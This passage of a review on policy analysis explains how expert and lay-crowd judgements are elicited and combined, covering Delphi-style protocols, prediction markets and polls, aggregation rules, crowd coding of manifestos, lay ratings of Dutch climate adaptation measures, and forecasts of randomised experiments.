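The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) also has a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Experts first research the question alone. For each probability, they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, in that order, because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. They then see one another's figures without names and discuss their reasons, while a facilitator checks that everyone has understood the question in the same way. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, without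 having to agree with the others, and the analyst normally combines these second estimates.

The upper and lower values are hard to check when the question concerns a single event. If an expert puts the chance of a flood between 20 and 50 per cent, the range could be right whether or not a flood happens. The main purpose of asking for these values is to improve the best estimate, and there is still little evidence on how well this works.

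The evidence for discussion in small groups is stronger. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* cites a 2018 experiment in which Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone and then agreed on an answer in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. With questions like these, somebody in a group may half remember the answer or know a good way to work it out, but a group discussing what a sea wall will prevent by 2050 has less relevant knowledge to draw on.

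### Testing the experts first

Delphi and IDEA usually give experts equal weight. Roger Cooke, whose study of 40 expert panels appeared in the previous section, devised a method that weights experts by their performance on test questions. Each expert first answers a set of these questions, which come from the same field as the real ones and to which the analyst knows the answers. For every quantity, the expert gives a low value that the true figure has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. Over many questions, the true figure should fall into the four resulting intervals 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time.

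The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match those percentages at least this badly by chance. The table shows two invented experts who each answered ten questions.

| | Truth below the low value | Between low value and median | Between median and high value | Above the high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
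| David | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Eva | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Eva's ranges were far too narrow and missed the true value six times out of ten. To get each expert's weight, the analyst multiplies their calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Information scores usually differ much less between experts than calibration scores do, so Eva's narrow ranges can't make up for her misses. Experts who score below a chosen cut-off get no weight. The combined answer is a weighted average of the experts' whole probability distributions.

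The method addresses overconfidence directly and doesn't rely on reputation, which is a poor guide to accuracy. But it needs test questions that resemble the real ones. An analyst can test a hydrologist on past river levels, but there are no known answers to test predictions of what happens when a country abandons its lowest land. Skill at the first kind of question may not carry over to the second.

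### Polls and markets

Panels of this kind suit a dozen or so people. Prediction polls and prediction markets can collect forecasts of events from hundreds. In a poll, each person states a probability, updates it as news arrives, and receives a Brier score after the outcome. In a market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if the event happens. A price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60 per cent, and anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Trading therefore combines the judgements into a single price, whereas the analyst has to combine the forecasts from a poll.

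Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran the first large, long-term experiment to compare prediction markets with prediction polls. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 participants in a US intelligence forecasting tournament to markets or polls. Some of the poll forecasters worked in teams, which had up to 15 members according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*. Over two seasons and 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But team polls were more accurate than the market once an algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. Their advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.

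The market in that experiment was a continuous double auction, in which a trader has to find another trader willing to take the opposite side. An alternative is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. For a contract that pays $100, a common formula is:

price of "yes" = $100 × e^(y/b) / [e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)]

Here y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares sold, and b sets how far each purchase moves the price. If b is 250 and the price starts at $50, buying 100 "yes" shares raises it to $59.87.

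In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to either an auction market or an automated one. On 147 questions, the auction had an average Brier score of 0.245 and the automated market 0.211, which is 14 per cent better. The tournament's scores run from 0 to 2, so always answering 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions would score 0.5, not 0.25. The auction did worst on questions that attracted few traders, as the theory predicts, though the correlation was weak.

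With the better market design, who was forecasting mattered more than which system they used. In the next season, ordinary forecasters were compared on 136 questions with superforecasters, who had finished in the top 2 per cent of their group in an earlier season.

| Brier score (lower is better) | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Automated market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll, simple mean | 0.228 | 0.166 |
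| Team poll, full algorithm | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Superforecasters were 21 per cent more accurate than ordinary crowds across the market and the fully processed poll, although the ordinary crowds were more than three times as large. The difference between the market and the poll was not statistically significant. Even a simple mean of the superforecasters' answers was more accurate than the ordinary forecasters' fully processed answers. This remained true when Atanasov and colleagues used only two teams of superforecasters, or 24 to 28 people.

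Selection may not fully explain why superforecasters did better. They also had more practice, received invitations to workshops, and in the polls had other superforecasters as teammates. The researchers did not assign them to the market or the poll at random. Finding them also took thousands of participants and hundreds of questions with known results, which few ministries have. Poll rankings predicted who would do well the next season better than market earnings did, with a correlation between seasons of 0.38 against 0.20. In the market, one large bet can account for most of a trader's earnings for the year. Still, the very best traders did as well as the best poll forecasters when they later worked in the same poll.

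Public prediction markets let an analyst use a crowd that somebody else has recruited, but their prices need careful interpretation. Blizovsky (2026) reports in *Research from Tel Aviv University* that, across more than a million forecasts on four platforms, prices were well calibrated on average but too high on military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low on elections.

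### Four ways to combine five forecasts

Suppose five people put the chance that a river will flood at 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Take the middle forecast | 0.70 |
| Mean | Add the forecasts and divide by five | 0.74 |
| Average of log-odds | Convert each forecast p to ln[p/(1 − p)], average, and convert back | 0.757 |
| Average of log-odds, pushed outward | Multiply the average log-odds by 1.5 before converting back | 0.846 |

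The five log-odds are 0.41, 0.85, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20. Their average is 1.137, which corresponds to a probability of 0.757. Multiplying the average by 1.5 gives log-odds of 1.705, or a probability of 0.846.

Log-odds stretch the ends of the probability scale. Going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies the odds by 11, as does going from 50 to about 92 per cent, so the two changes are equally large in log-odds. Averaging log-odds therefore gives confident forecasts more influence, sometimes too much. If the most confident person says 0.999 instead of 0.9, the average of log-odds rises to 0.889, while the mean rises only to 0.76 and the median stays at 0.70. A forecast of exactly 0 or 1 cannot be converted to log-odds, so analysts usually replace such answers with 0.01 or 0.99.

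Moving a forecast towards 0 or 1 is a bigger step than choosing among averages. Raising it from 0.757 to 0.846 improves the average Brier score only if floods follow such forecasts more than about 80 per cent of the time, the midpoint of the two numbers.

Pushing the average forecast further from 50 per cent can make it more accurate when people know different things. Suppose a river floods in half of all winters. One person has seen the snow measurements, another has seen the soil measurements, and each finding independently triples the odds of a flood. Each person says 75 per cent, so their average is also 75 per cent. But someone with both findings would triple the odds twice, from even to nine to one, and say 90 per cent. If both people had read the same snow report, 75 per cent would be right, and pushing it to 90 would count one piece of evidence twice.

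Assuming that the five forecasters have completely separate evidence means adding their log-odds, which gives 99.7 per cent. A factor of 1.5 is a compromise between this assumption and treating all their evidence as shared. Atanasov and colleagues estimated their factors from earlier seasons and used 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters.

The usual formula also assumes that 50 per cent is the natural starting point, which is often false. Suppose a river floods in one winter out of ten, and two people with separate evidence each put the chance of a flood this winter at 20 per cent. Their combined evidence implies a chance of 36 per cent, but the formula, using a factor of 1.5, pushes the estimate away from 50 per cent and so lowers it to 11 per cent when it should rise.

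### Bias, information and noise

An analyst who knows why forecasts are wrong can choose a rule that deals with the cause. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, divide the sources of error into bias, noise and lack of information. In their model, an event happens if the sum of all the influences on it, Z, is above zero. A forecaster has only an impression of that sum, Y. Then:

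- bias = mean of Y − mean of Z
- information = covariance of Y and Z
- noise = variance of Y − information

Bias is a consistent tendency to err in one direction, information is the part of a forecaster's impression that varies with what actually influences the outcome, and noise is the part that varies for unrelated reasons.

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to yes-or-no questions from the same intelligence tournament. Thirty days before the outcome, averaging the probabilities of untrained people who worked alone reduced noise, which improved the expected Brier score (on a scale from 0 to 1) by about 0.07. But averaging also pulled forecasts towards 50 per cent and diluted what the better-informed people knew, which cancelled about 0.02 of that gain. Averaging on a stretched scale much like log-odds avoided most of this loss.

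Prediction markets reduced bias and noise and drew out more information. They improved accuracy more than any other method that needs no past results. A more complex statistical method, which pushes the average outward according to how much people seem to know separately, also reduced bias and noise and drew out more information. But it did worse than the stretched average in crowds made up almost entirely of teammates. Teammates had already shared what they knew, so their remaining disagreement was mostly noise, and the method treated some of it as information. For superforecasters, none of these statistical rules was significantly better than another.

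For distant events, where hardly anyone has inside knowledge, Satopää and colleagues suggest giving forecasters a relevant base rate, such as how often similar rivers flood, and then averaging their forecasts. This is sensible advice for policy work, but "distant" in their data meant up to 60 days before the outcome. The results also come from geopolitical questions and a model in which all forecasters in a group are equally good on average.

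### Should some people count for more?

The most obvious refinement is to give more weight to people who have been accurate before. The algorithm that Atanasov and colleagues used gave the most accurate member of the ordinary teams about 16 times the weight of the median member. Such weights help if differences in past accuracy reflect skill, but do harm if they reflect luck.

Weighting judges by past accuracy can add more error when the weights are wrong than it removes when they are right. Suppose two judges make independent errors with variances of 100 and 150. The best weights are 60 per cent for the better judge and 40 per cent for the other, which give an error variance of 60. Equal weights give 62.5. If a short track record leads the analyst to mistake one judge for the other and reverse the weights, the variance is 70. Compared with equal weights, the possible loss is three times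 the possible gain, so the analyst needs to be fairly sure who is better. *Getting more wisdom from the crowd* offers a statistical test of whether there are enough past judgements to trust a weighted average over a simple one.

When there is no record of respondents' past accuracy, an analyst can ask them to predict one another's answers. Suppose a survey asks whether The Hague is the capital of the Netherlands, and 60 per cent wrongly say yes. On average, respondents predict that 76 per cent will say yes, because even those who know that the capital is Amsterdam expect others to make the mistake. The "surprisingly popular" rule selects the answer that more people give than predicted. Here it correctly selects "no", which 40 per cent of respondents gave, compared with the predicted 24 per cent.

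Related methods for probabilities use the same kind of question to estimate how much of the crowd's opinion rests on shared information. Experiments suggest that one such method works best in moderate to large crowds whose members disagree strongly. All these methods depend on some members knowing more than the rest and realising it, so they can't help with a question about 2050 on which everyone is equally ignorant.

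### The test of 516 algorithms

Researchers who propose a new rule for combining forecasts usually test it themselves, on data they have chosen. König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues (2026) organised a much harder test in *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms challenges the predictability*. They invited research teams to submit algorithms, and 129 teams sent in 516. The forecasts came from 1,182 people and covered economics, politics, climate and sports over six months. All the algorithms faced identical conditions. The organisers registered their analysis plan in advance and reported on every entry, including the failures.

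The share of algorithms that significantly beat the mean and the median varied by domain, and the gains were largest in politics and climate. Good performance was also more likely to continue in those two domains than in economics and sports, where an analyst would have had less reason to choose an algorithm for its recent success.

The researchers had expected various features of the algorithms to predict accuracy, but only the use of already known outcomes clearly did. Algorithms typically used these outcomes to measure forecasters' past errors or to train a model, and doing so predicted greater accuracy only in politics and climate. No characteristic of the researchers consistently explained the differences in accuracy. They were also overconfident when predicting how their own and other teams' algorithms would perform.

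König-Kersting and colleagues contrast these results with earlier evidence for particular weights. Their study conflicts less with the tournament studies than it seems to. The algorithm in *Crowd Prediction Systems* learned its weights and its outward push from three seasons with 346 resolved questions, nearly all about international politics, and the new study also found that using known outcomes helped in that domain. The new study does undermine the hope that a clever weighting scheme will work on a new subject, or without a record of results. It doesn't prove that any particular scheme is useless, because the teams' algorithms differed in many ways at once, so the effect of a single feature is hard to isolate.

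### A default for the analyst

Most policy analysts have one set of questions, a few weeks and no record of past forecasts. In that position, the following procedure is easy to defend:

1. Write questions that events could settle, and supply any relevant base rate.
2. Recruit about ten people from more than one profession. If some have a proven forecasting record, prefer them.
3. Ask each person privately for numbers and reasons, with a range for each quantity.
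4. Share the answers without names, discuss the largest disagreements, and ask for second private estimates.
5. Combine the second estimates with equal weights, using the median for quantities and the average of log-odds for probabilities, after replacing any answer below 0.01 or above 0.99 with that limit.

The median protects against slips and wild guesses, and Siqueira Neto and Fontanari found that it has advantages over the mean for combining economists' forecasts. The analyst should choose the rule before seeing the answers, to avoid the temptation to pick the result that suits. The analyst should weight judgements unequally, or push the combined estimate towards the extremes, only when there are enough settled questions on the same subject to show that these adjustments help on cases not used to set them.

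The analyst should also report how far apart the estimates were and whether the choice of rule affects the decision. For the five flood forecasts, the median, the mean and the average of log-odds range from 0.70 to 0.757. If a barrier is worth building at 0.757 but not at 0.70, more evidence about the river would help the analyst more than a better formula.

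## Can lay crowds code data and rate policy measures as experts do?

Paid online workers have matched experts at coding documents when everything they needed was on the screen, but have done worse when they had to supply background knowledge. Rating a policy measure takes a lot of background knowledge. When researchers gave the 96 Dutch climate measures to two lay crowds, the crowds favoured very different measures from the experts.

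### Coding party manifestos

Political scientists use election manifestos to track parties' positions over time. Traditionally, an expert reads each manifesto and sorts its sentences into categories. Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2015), in *Crowd-Sourced Text Analysis*, tested whether paid online workers could do this. They used the 18,263 sentences in the Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat manifestos for the six British general elections from 1987 to 2010.

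Readers classified each manifesto sentence as economic policy, social policy or neither. They rated economic sentences on a five-point scale from very left to very right, and social ones from liberal to conservative. Combining the ratings gave each manifesto a position on each scale. A statistical model that adjusted for readers' rating habits and for difficult sentences produced almost the same positions as a simple average.

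Four to six experts, all political scientists or graduate students, coded each sentence. The researchers then gave the same sentences and instructions to 1,488 workers in 49 countries, who supplied 215,107 judgements. Workers saw the sentences in random order, with two sentences of context on either side and without the party's name. Hiding the name was sensible because, in a separate test, coders tended to rate the same Conservative sentences as more right-wing when they knew the party.

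Across the 18 manifestos, the crowd's positions correlated with the experts' at 0.96 for economic policy and 0.92 for social policy. Both groups detected Labour's sharp move to the right between 1987 and 1997. Highly correlated scores can still differ in level or spread, and the crowd workers used the ends of the scale less than the experts did. On a stricter measure that penalises such differences, agreement was 0.95 for economic policy and 0.84 for social policy.

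Six experts read all 5,444 sentences in the 1987 and 1997 manifestos and agreed unanimously on the subject of only 35 per cent. The crowd could still match the experts' overall verdict because a typical manifesto has about a thousand sentences. With five workers per sentence, the estimate of its position draws on about 5,000 judgements, and most of the errors cancel out. It took about 15 workers per sentence to match the precision of five or six experts, but most of the gain came from the first five. Benoit and colleagues warn that shorter documents would probably need more workers per sentence.

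The researchers also screened the workers, who had to code eight out of ten test sentences correctly before they could start. About one in ten sentences in the job was a hidden test, and anyone whose accuracy fell below 80 per cent lost the job and received no pay for rejected work. All the experts had agreed on the answers to these test sentences, so the screening favoured workers who read as the experts do. This probably accounts for some of the agreement between the crowd and the experts. An analyst who wants to copy the method still needs a few experts to prepare the tests.

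### Speed, price and other languages

Once the system was running, the researchers used it to estimate where eight British parties stood on immigration in 2010, which the standard manifesto data didn't cover. Workers made about 22,000 judgements on 7,070 sentences in five hours, for $360 in total. To save money, the system stopped after three judgements if all three workers agreed that a sentence had nothing to do with immigration, as was clear for about 96 per cent of the sentences. The resulting party positions had a correlation of 0.96 with those from a separate expert survey.

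Two months later, the researchers ran the whole job again, and the new results correlated at 0.93 with the old ones. The two runs weren't completely independent. The first used 51 people and the second 48, but only 85 different people took part, so 14 must have worked on both.

Crowd ratings of a European Parliament debate could be checked against how the speakers then voted, rather than against expert judgements. The debate was about whether governments could go on subsidising uncompetitive coal mines. Workers read official translations of the speeches in six languages and rated each speaker's support for the subsidies. In every language, their ratings separated all the speakers who voted in favour from all those who voted against. The ratings correlated between languages at 0.92 to 0.97, and coding the debate cost between $44 and $109 per language.

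Crowds can also code material other than text. Pew Research Center's *Crowdsourcing a video coding project* reports that online workers can code videos as effectively as trained research assistants.

Benoit and colleagues gave the crowd a simpler coding task than the one experts usually do. The Manifesto Project sorts sentences into 56 categories, and the researchers judged that no one could write instructions that would get a worldwide crowd to apply such a scheme reliably. Trained experts also apply it inconsistently. The simpler scheme was enough to place parties on two broad scales, but some coding tasks may not break down into simple questions.

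### When the answer is not in the text

In all these jobs, the researchers found the material and gave it to the workers. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2017), in *Experts, Coders, and Crowds*, point out that many political science projects require coders to find the relevant information as well as judge it. Several members of the team work on Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), which measures democracy around the world, largely by surveying experts on each country.

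Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues compared data from crowdsourced and expert surveys. When a task required knowledge of the context and the concepts, the crowd's data differed substantively from those of both experts and trained coders. The journal version (2025) compared tasks by how complex the information was, how easy it was to obtain, and whether anyone could verify it. Crowds could replace trained coders on fairly simple searches for information, but there was little evidence that they could replace experts, who have to find information and combine it.

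The results are compatible with those of Benoit and colleagues. A lay crowd can replace experts when short instructions are enough for a worker to find the answer in the material supplied, or to look it up easily. It is unlikely to replace them when the answer depends on combining scattered information with knowledge the worker lacks. For example, most people could look up whether a country's constitution limits presidents to two terms. Judging whether its courts are independent in practice would require knowing which cases mattered, who appointed the judges and what happened to judges who ruled against the government.

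Crowds can also lose their usual advantages of low cost and plentiful workers in this kind of work. Marquardt and colleagues found that crowd workers can cost more than experts when a project covers many countries, and that there were too few workers to repeat the exercise reliably. Even a worldwide pool of millions can include few people from the one place a job requires. In their climate experiment, Prpić and colleagues could not recruit an all-Dutch crowd on Amazon's Mechanical Turk at any price they tried, and had to use another platform.

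For policy analysis, the best use of a lay crowd is therefore to extract information from documents. Suppose each of the roughly 1,600 adaptation actions that countries have reported under the Paris Agreement came with a 100-sentence report, and an analyst wanted to find every sentence that gives a measured result. If such sentences were as rare as those on immigration, and the analyst used the same stopping rule, the job would need about 490,000 judgements. At about 1.6 cents each, the price of the immigration job, these would cost about $8,000. However, paid workers may now hand such tasks to an AI system. The crowd could find a sentence reporting that flood losses fell by a third, but someone would have to know what else had changed to judge whether a flood barrier caused the fall.

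### Giving the Dutch measures to two crowds

Rating a measure is harder than finding a sentence, because most of what a rater needs to know isn't in the measure's description. In July and August 2014, Prpić and colleagues asked two crowds of workers to rate the 96 Dutch measures, using the experts' five criteria and 1-to-5 scale. One crowd lived in the Netherlands, and the other, the "at-large" crowd, could live anywhere. The researchers wanted to know whether lay people would reproduce the experts' ratings, and whether living in the country made a difference.

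The researchers gave workers the same climate scenario as the experts, but each online task covered only one measure, whereas the experts had assessed all 96 together. After eight pilot tests to settle the wording and price, the researchers offered between one and five cents per task. They collected 25 sets of ratings for each measure from the Dutch crowd and an average of 23.5 from the at-large crowd, for a total of 23,280 individual ratings at roughly a cent each.

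A task typically took 30 to 45 seconds and asked for five ratings, which left six to nine seconds for each, including the time to read the question. The researchers don't report using hidden test questions like those in the manifesto study. Such questions would be harder to write here, because nobody knows the correct rating for a measure such as a floating greenhouse. But the researchers could have checked whether workers were paying attention, for instance by telling them to choose a particular number.

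The crowds may also have been less diverse than they appear. Prpić and colleagues estimate that about 240 people took part in the Dutch crowd, and that about 10 per cent of them rated all 96 measures. But those 24 people would have supplied 2,304 of the 2,400 sets of ratings, leaving only 96 sets for the other 216 people. That is fewer than one each, so the two estimates can't both be exactly right. If they are even roughly right, about two dozen people supplied nearly all the ratings.

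### How do the lists compare?

The researchers took the median rating on each criterion and combined the medians using the experts' weights. The table lists each crowd's top 15 measures in the order the researchers printed them, with each measure's number in the original Dutch list and its weighted score from the experts whom de Bruin and colleagues consulted.

| Place | Dutch crowd | No. | Expert score | At-large crowd | No. | Expert score |
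|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crop rotation and planting dates | 1 | 3.1 | Solar energy | 79 | 2.2 |
| 2 | Self-sufficiency in roughage (animal feed) | 6 | 1.6 | Water management and agriculture | 11 | 3.4 |
| 3 | Water management and agriculture | 11 | 3.4 | Protection of vital infrastructure | 59 | 3.1 |
| 4 | Choice of crop variety | 2 | 3.5 | Different modes of transport | 84 | 4.7 |
| 5 | Crops for biomass | 3 | 2.8 | Agri-environmental schemes | 33 | 3.6 |
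| 6 | Irrigation | 5 | 2.9 | Educational programmes | 38 | 4.3 |
| 7 | Floating greenhouses | 14 | 1.9 | Revision of sewers | 89 | 4.2 |
| 8 | Limits on timber imports | 19 | 1.6 | More space for water | 40 | 4.9 |
| 9 | Fishing quotas | 22 | 2.6 | Public awareness | 67 | 4.2 |
| 10 | Ecosystem management in fisheries | 24 | 4.2 | Wind energy | 78 | 2.2 |
| 11 | New forests and mixed tree species | 31 | 4.3 | Low-energy houses | 88 | 4.5 |
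| 12 | Wind energy | 78 | 2.2 | Water storage near cities | 90 | 4.0 |
| 13 | Water storage on farmland | 7 | 3.7 | Emergency systems for tunnels | 91 | 3.7 |
| 14 | Changes in farming systems | 10 | 3.8 | Integrated coastal zone management | 35 | 4.9 |
| 15 | Adaptation to salty farmland | 16 | 2.6 | Protection of vital objects | 58 | 3.1 |

The experts' top 15 measures are those they scored 4.4 or above. The Dutch crowd's list includes none of them. The at-large crowd's list includes four of them: different modes of transport, more space for water, low-energy houses and integrated coastal zone management.

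Two lists of 15 measures drawn at random from 96 would share 2.3 on average (15 × 15/96). They would share none about 6 per cent of the time and four or more about 18 per cent of the time, so neither crowd's overlap with the experts is clearly different from chance. The two crowds' lists share two measures, wind energy and water management in agriculture, which is also about what chance would produce.

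The average expert score is 3.4 across all 96 measures, 2.9 across the Dutch crowd's favourites and 3.8 across the at-large crowd's. About 95 per cent of random selections of 15 measures would average between 2.9 and 3.9, so the two lists are near opposite ends of that range. The at-large crowd may have had some ability to recognise the measures that experts rated highly. The Dutch crowd's list shows no sign of this ability, even though that crowd lived in the country concerned.

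This comparison is still a weak test, because it ignores most of the data. The researchers had crowd and expert scores for all 96 measures, and a correlation across them would be much more informative than a comparison of the top 15. They report no measure of agreement between the crowd and the experts. It's also hard to say how much agreement to expect without knowing how closely a second panel of experts would have reproduced the first panel's ranking. In the manifesto study, Benoit and colleagues measured how much the experts disagreed with each other before they judged the crowd.

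### Did ties decide the order?

The median of 25 whole-number ratings is itself a whole number, so measures with very different ratings can receive the same score. If 13 workers give a measure a 4 and the other 12 give it a 1, the median is 4 and the mean is 2.56. If the other 12 give it a 5 instead, the median is still 4, but the mean is 4.48. Combining five medians into a weighted sum can still leave ties. If every median were either 3 or 4, the formula could produce only 19 different scores for the 96 measures, so many would tie.

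The researchers don't print the scores, but the order of the lists suggests ties. In the Dutch crowd's list, the original numbers form three rising runs, from 1 to 11, 2 to 78 and 7 to 16. A spreadsheet would produce this pattern if it sorted the measures by score and left tied ones in their original order. If the order of the 15 measures were unrelated to their original numbers, three or fewer runs would occur about once in 94,000 times. The at-large list has five runs, and five or fewer would occur about once in 80 times. The original list therefore probably decided the order of many tied measures.

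Ties can affect which measures make the list only at the cut-off. If measures numbered 7, 10 and 16 tied with others further down the original list, they may have taken the last three places in the Dutch crowd's top 15 because their numbers were lower. In that case, the other 12 would have made the list however the researchers broke the ties. In the at-large list, only the last two places are in doubt. One went to integrated coastal zone management, one of the four measures that match the experts' top 15.

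Ties alone therefore do not explain the Dutch crowd's preference for agriculture. Agriculture, which here includes forestry and fisheries, accounts for 27 of the 96 measures, so a random 15 would contain about four. The crowd's list of 15 has 13, including ten of the first 12. Even within agriculture, the crowd's choices bore little relation to the experts' scores. The experts gave the 13 listed measures an average score of 2.9 and the other 14 an average of 2.7.

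Dutch workers may have cared more about farming, or found crops easier to picture than "risk based allocation policy". The order of the list may also have favoured agriculture. All the agricultural measures are in the first 27 places, so if workers saw the tasks in that order and gave lower ratings as they tired, agriculture would have ranked highest whatever they thought of it. The published results can't separate these explanations. The at-large list contains only one agricultural measure, so any such effect was not common to both crowds. Showing the measures in random order, as Benoit and colleagues did with sentences, would have prevented the problem.

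An analyst who repeats the experiment should also use the mean rather than the median for ratings on a five-point scale. The median protects an estimate of a large quantity from wild guesses, but a five-point scale already limits how far one rating can shift the mean. Using the median there discards information that could separate close options.

### What the workers had to go on

Some of the crowds' choices suggest that workers misunderstood the task. Both crowds put wind energy in their top 15, and the at-large crowd put solar energy first, but the experts gave each measure a score of only 2.2. Wind and solar power help to limit climate change by cutting emissions. The question was how to prepare the Netherlands for the effects of climate change, and cutting emissions counted for only 10 per cent of the score. Workers may have rated these measures on how well they cut emissions, because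 many people associate climate policy with that goal.

The experts also knew more about what the options meant. Some had helped to identify the options, and others had broad experience of adaptation. Three of the six measures that tied for first in the experts' ranking, "risk based allocation policy", "risk management as basic strategy" and "new institutional alliances", appear in neither crowd's top 15. A worker with half a minute cannot connect such phrases to concrete proposals as someone who has spent months discussing flood planning can. De Bruin and colleagues counted self-sufficiency in roughage among the measures that scored low or very low on every criterion, yet it came second in the Dutch crowd's list. A worker who doesn't know how Dutch farms feed their cattle has little basis for judging it.

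Marquardt and colleagues found that crowds gave different answers from experts on this kind of task. Recruiting more workers would not help much, because they would all lack the same information. Giving workers a page on each measure, explaining what it involves, whom it would protect and what evidence exists, might help, but somebody would have to write 96 of these pages. For most measures, the Dutch team had no usable figures on costs or benefits.

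### Disagreement that is not error

Some of the criteria mix fact and value, so the experts' scores are not a set of correct answers either. To rate a measure's importance, an expert has to judge both how many fields it would keep dry, which is a factual question, and whether a flooded nature reserve counts as "major damage", which depends partly on what people care about. For urgency, an expert can estimate when an ecosystem would be beyond repair, but not how much anyone should pay to prevent that damage.

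The scale added to the ambiguity because it ran from "very low priority" to "very high priority" on every criterion. People asked about priority may well say what they want a government to do. A Dutch worker who gave irrigation a high score may have believed that it would prevent large losses, or that farmers' losses deserve more attention than other people's. Evidence could contradict only the first of these beliefs.

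Workers who disagree with the experts are therefore not necessarily wrong, but their disagreement does not show that the public has different values, because a worker who misread the question could have given the same rating as one who cares deeply about farming. The ratings are also a poor guide to public opinion, since neither crowd was a representative sample of the Dutch population. The at-large crowd came somewhat closer to the experts, but people who live elsewhere have little claim to decide what the Dutch should value.

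A better design would ask specialists and the public different questions. De Bruin and colleagues built their ranking system so that any person or group could enter their own weights for the five criteria and see how the ranking changed. An analyst could leave the 480 scores to specialists and ask a representative sample of the public for only the five weights. But it's hard to say in the abstract whether "co-benefits" should get 15 or 25 per cent of the weight. Most people would find it easier to choose between options if they were told the effects of each.

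### Asking the public to choose

In participatory value evaluation, researchers tell members of the public what each policy option is expected to do and ask which ones they would recommend. Researchers typically also set a limit, such as a budget, so that people can't choose everything.

Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021), in *Public participation in crisis policymaking*, used the method during the COVID-19 pandemic. About 30,000 Dutch citizens advised the government on eight options for relaxing lockdown measures. The researchers described each option's effects on society, including its effect on the healthcare system, and participants recommended the options they preferred. Participants therefore judged whether the benefits of relaxing a restriction were worth it, without having to estimate effects such as how many more patients hospitals would receive.

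The choices can show how people value the effects of the options as well as the options themselves. Suppose a town can afford one of two flood schemes. Scheme A protects more homes, but Scheme B also restores a wetland. Researchers tell different participants that A protects 50, 100, 150 or 200 more homes than B. Most people choose B when the difference is 50, and most choose A when it is 200. If they are evenly split at 150, the typical participant values the wetland about as much as protecting 150 more homes. Analysts can use that figure to compare other schemes that affect homes and wetlands, if people would value those homes and wetlands in the same way.

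The same approach could work for the Dutch climate measures. Specialists could estimate how a few combinations of measures would affect homes, farms and nature, with a range for each estimate. The public could then choose among the combinations within a fixed budget. This would keep the number of options manageable, and participants would not have to judge technical questions such as the merits of roughage.

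A Brier score can't assess participants' preferences, because no later event can show whether a preference was right. An analyst has to check instead whether the participants understood the information and whether they resemble the population. Even a large sample may be unrepresentative. Suppose half the country favours reopening restaurants, but supporters are one and a half times as likely to take part as opponents. Then 60 per cent of participants will favour it, whether there are 300 of them or 30,000. Weighting the answers by age, region and other known characteristics helps only if those characteristics explain why supporters were more likely to take part.

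The recommendations also depend on the effects that the researchers describe. Someone who supports reopening restaurants because they expect hospitals to cope might oppose it if the expected number of patients were twice as high. Showing participants several estimates would reveal how much their choices depend on the estimate, but not which estimate is correct.

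## Can crowds predict which policy will work?

Expert crowds have usually picked the more effective of two policy measures, especially when the effects clearly differed. They have been much worse at predicting the size of the effects, which both experts and lay people tend to overestimate. When researchers tested many similar measures at once, forecasters often could not rank them at all.

### Testing forecasts against experiments

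Researchers check crowds' predictions about policies against the results of randomised experiments. They tell the forecasters who takes part, what each group receives and which outcome the experiment measures. The forecasters predict each group's result without seeing it, and the researchers compare these predictions with the measured treatment effects.

A forecast can rank policies correctly even if it misjudges the size of their effects. Suppose three reminder letters raise vaccination rates by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, and a crowd predicts 5, 6 and 8. The crowd's average absolute error (the distance between prediction and result) is 4 points, as large as the biggest real effect, but it ranks the letters correctly. Researchers score the ranking with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the measured one, 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.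 The measured effects also contain chance error, so a small experiment can put two policies in the wrong order and make a good forecast look bad.

The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of their experiments' results, gathered more than 1,600 predictions for 19 projects in its first ten months. Recording forecasts beforehand makes it harder to claim afterwards that a result was obvious. Specialists can be hard to recruit. For *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), researchers invited 71 academics who had published on these games, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. Only six completed the forecasts, and another 47 academics came from the platform's general pool.

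The researchers also recruited 500 online workers, who earned $2 plus a bonus for accuracy. For each experiment, the best tenth of predictions earned 50 cents, the second tenth 15 cents, the third 4 cents, and the fourth 1 cent. Prizes that fall this sharply with rank may tempt people to gamble on an unusual answer instead of giving their best estimate. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) applies the same kind of test to language models.

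### Choosing between two policies

In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis combined forecasts of the results of seven large randomised experiments. The experiments tested policies including psychotherapy and cash transfers in Kenya, job training and wage subsidies for women in Jordan, and short messages in the United States. A different group of academics, mostly economists and PhD students, forecast the results of each experiment. In total, 863 people made 9,295 forecasts.

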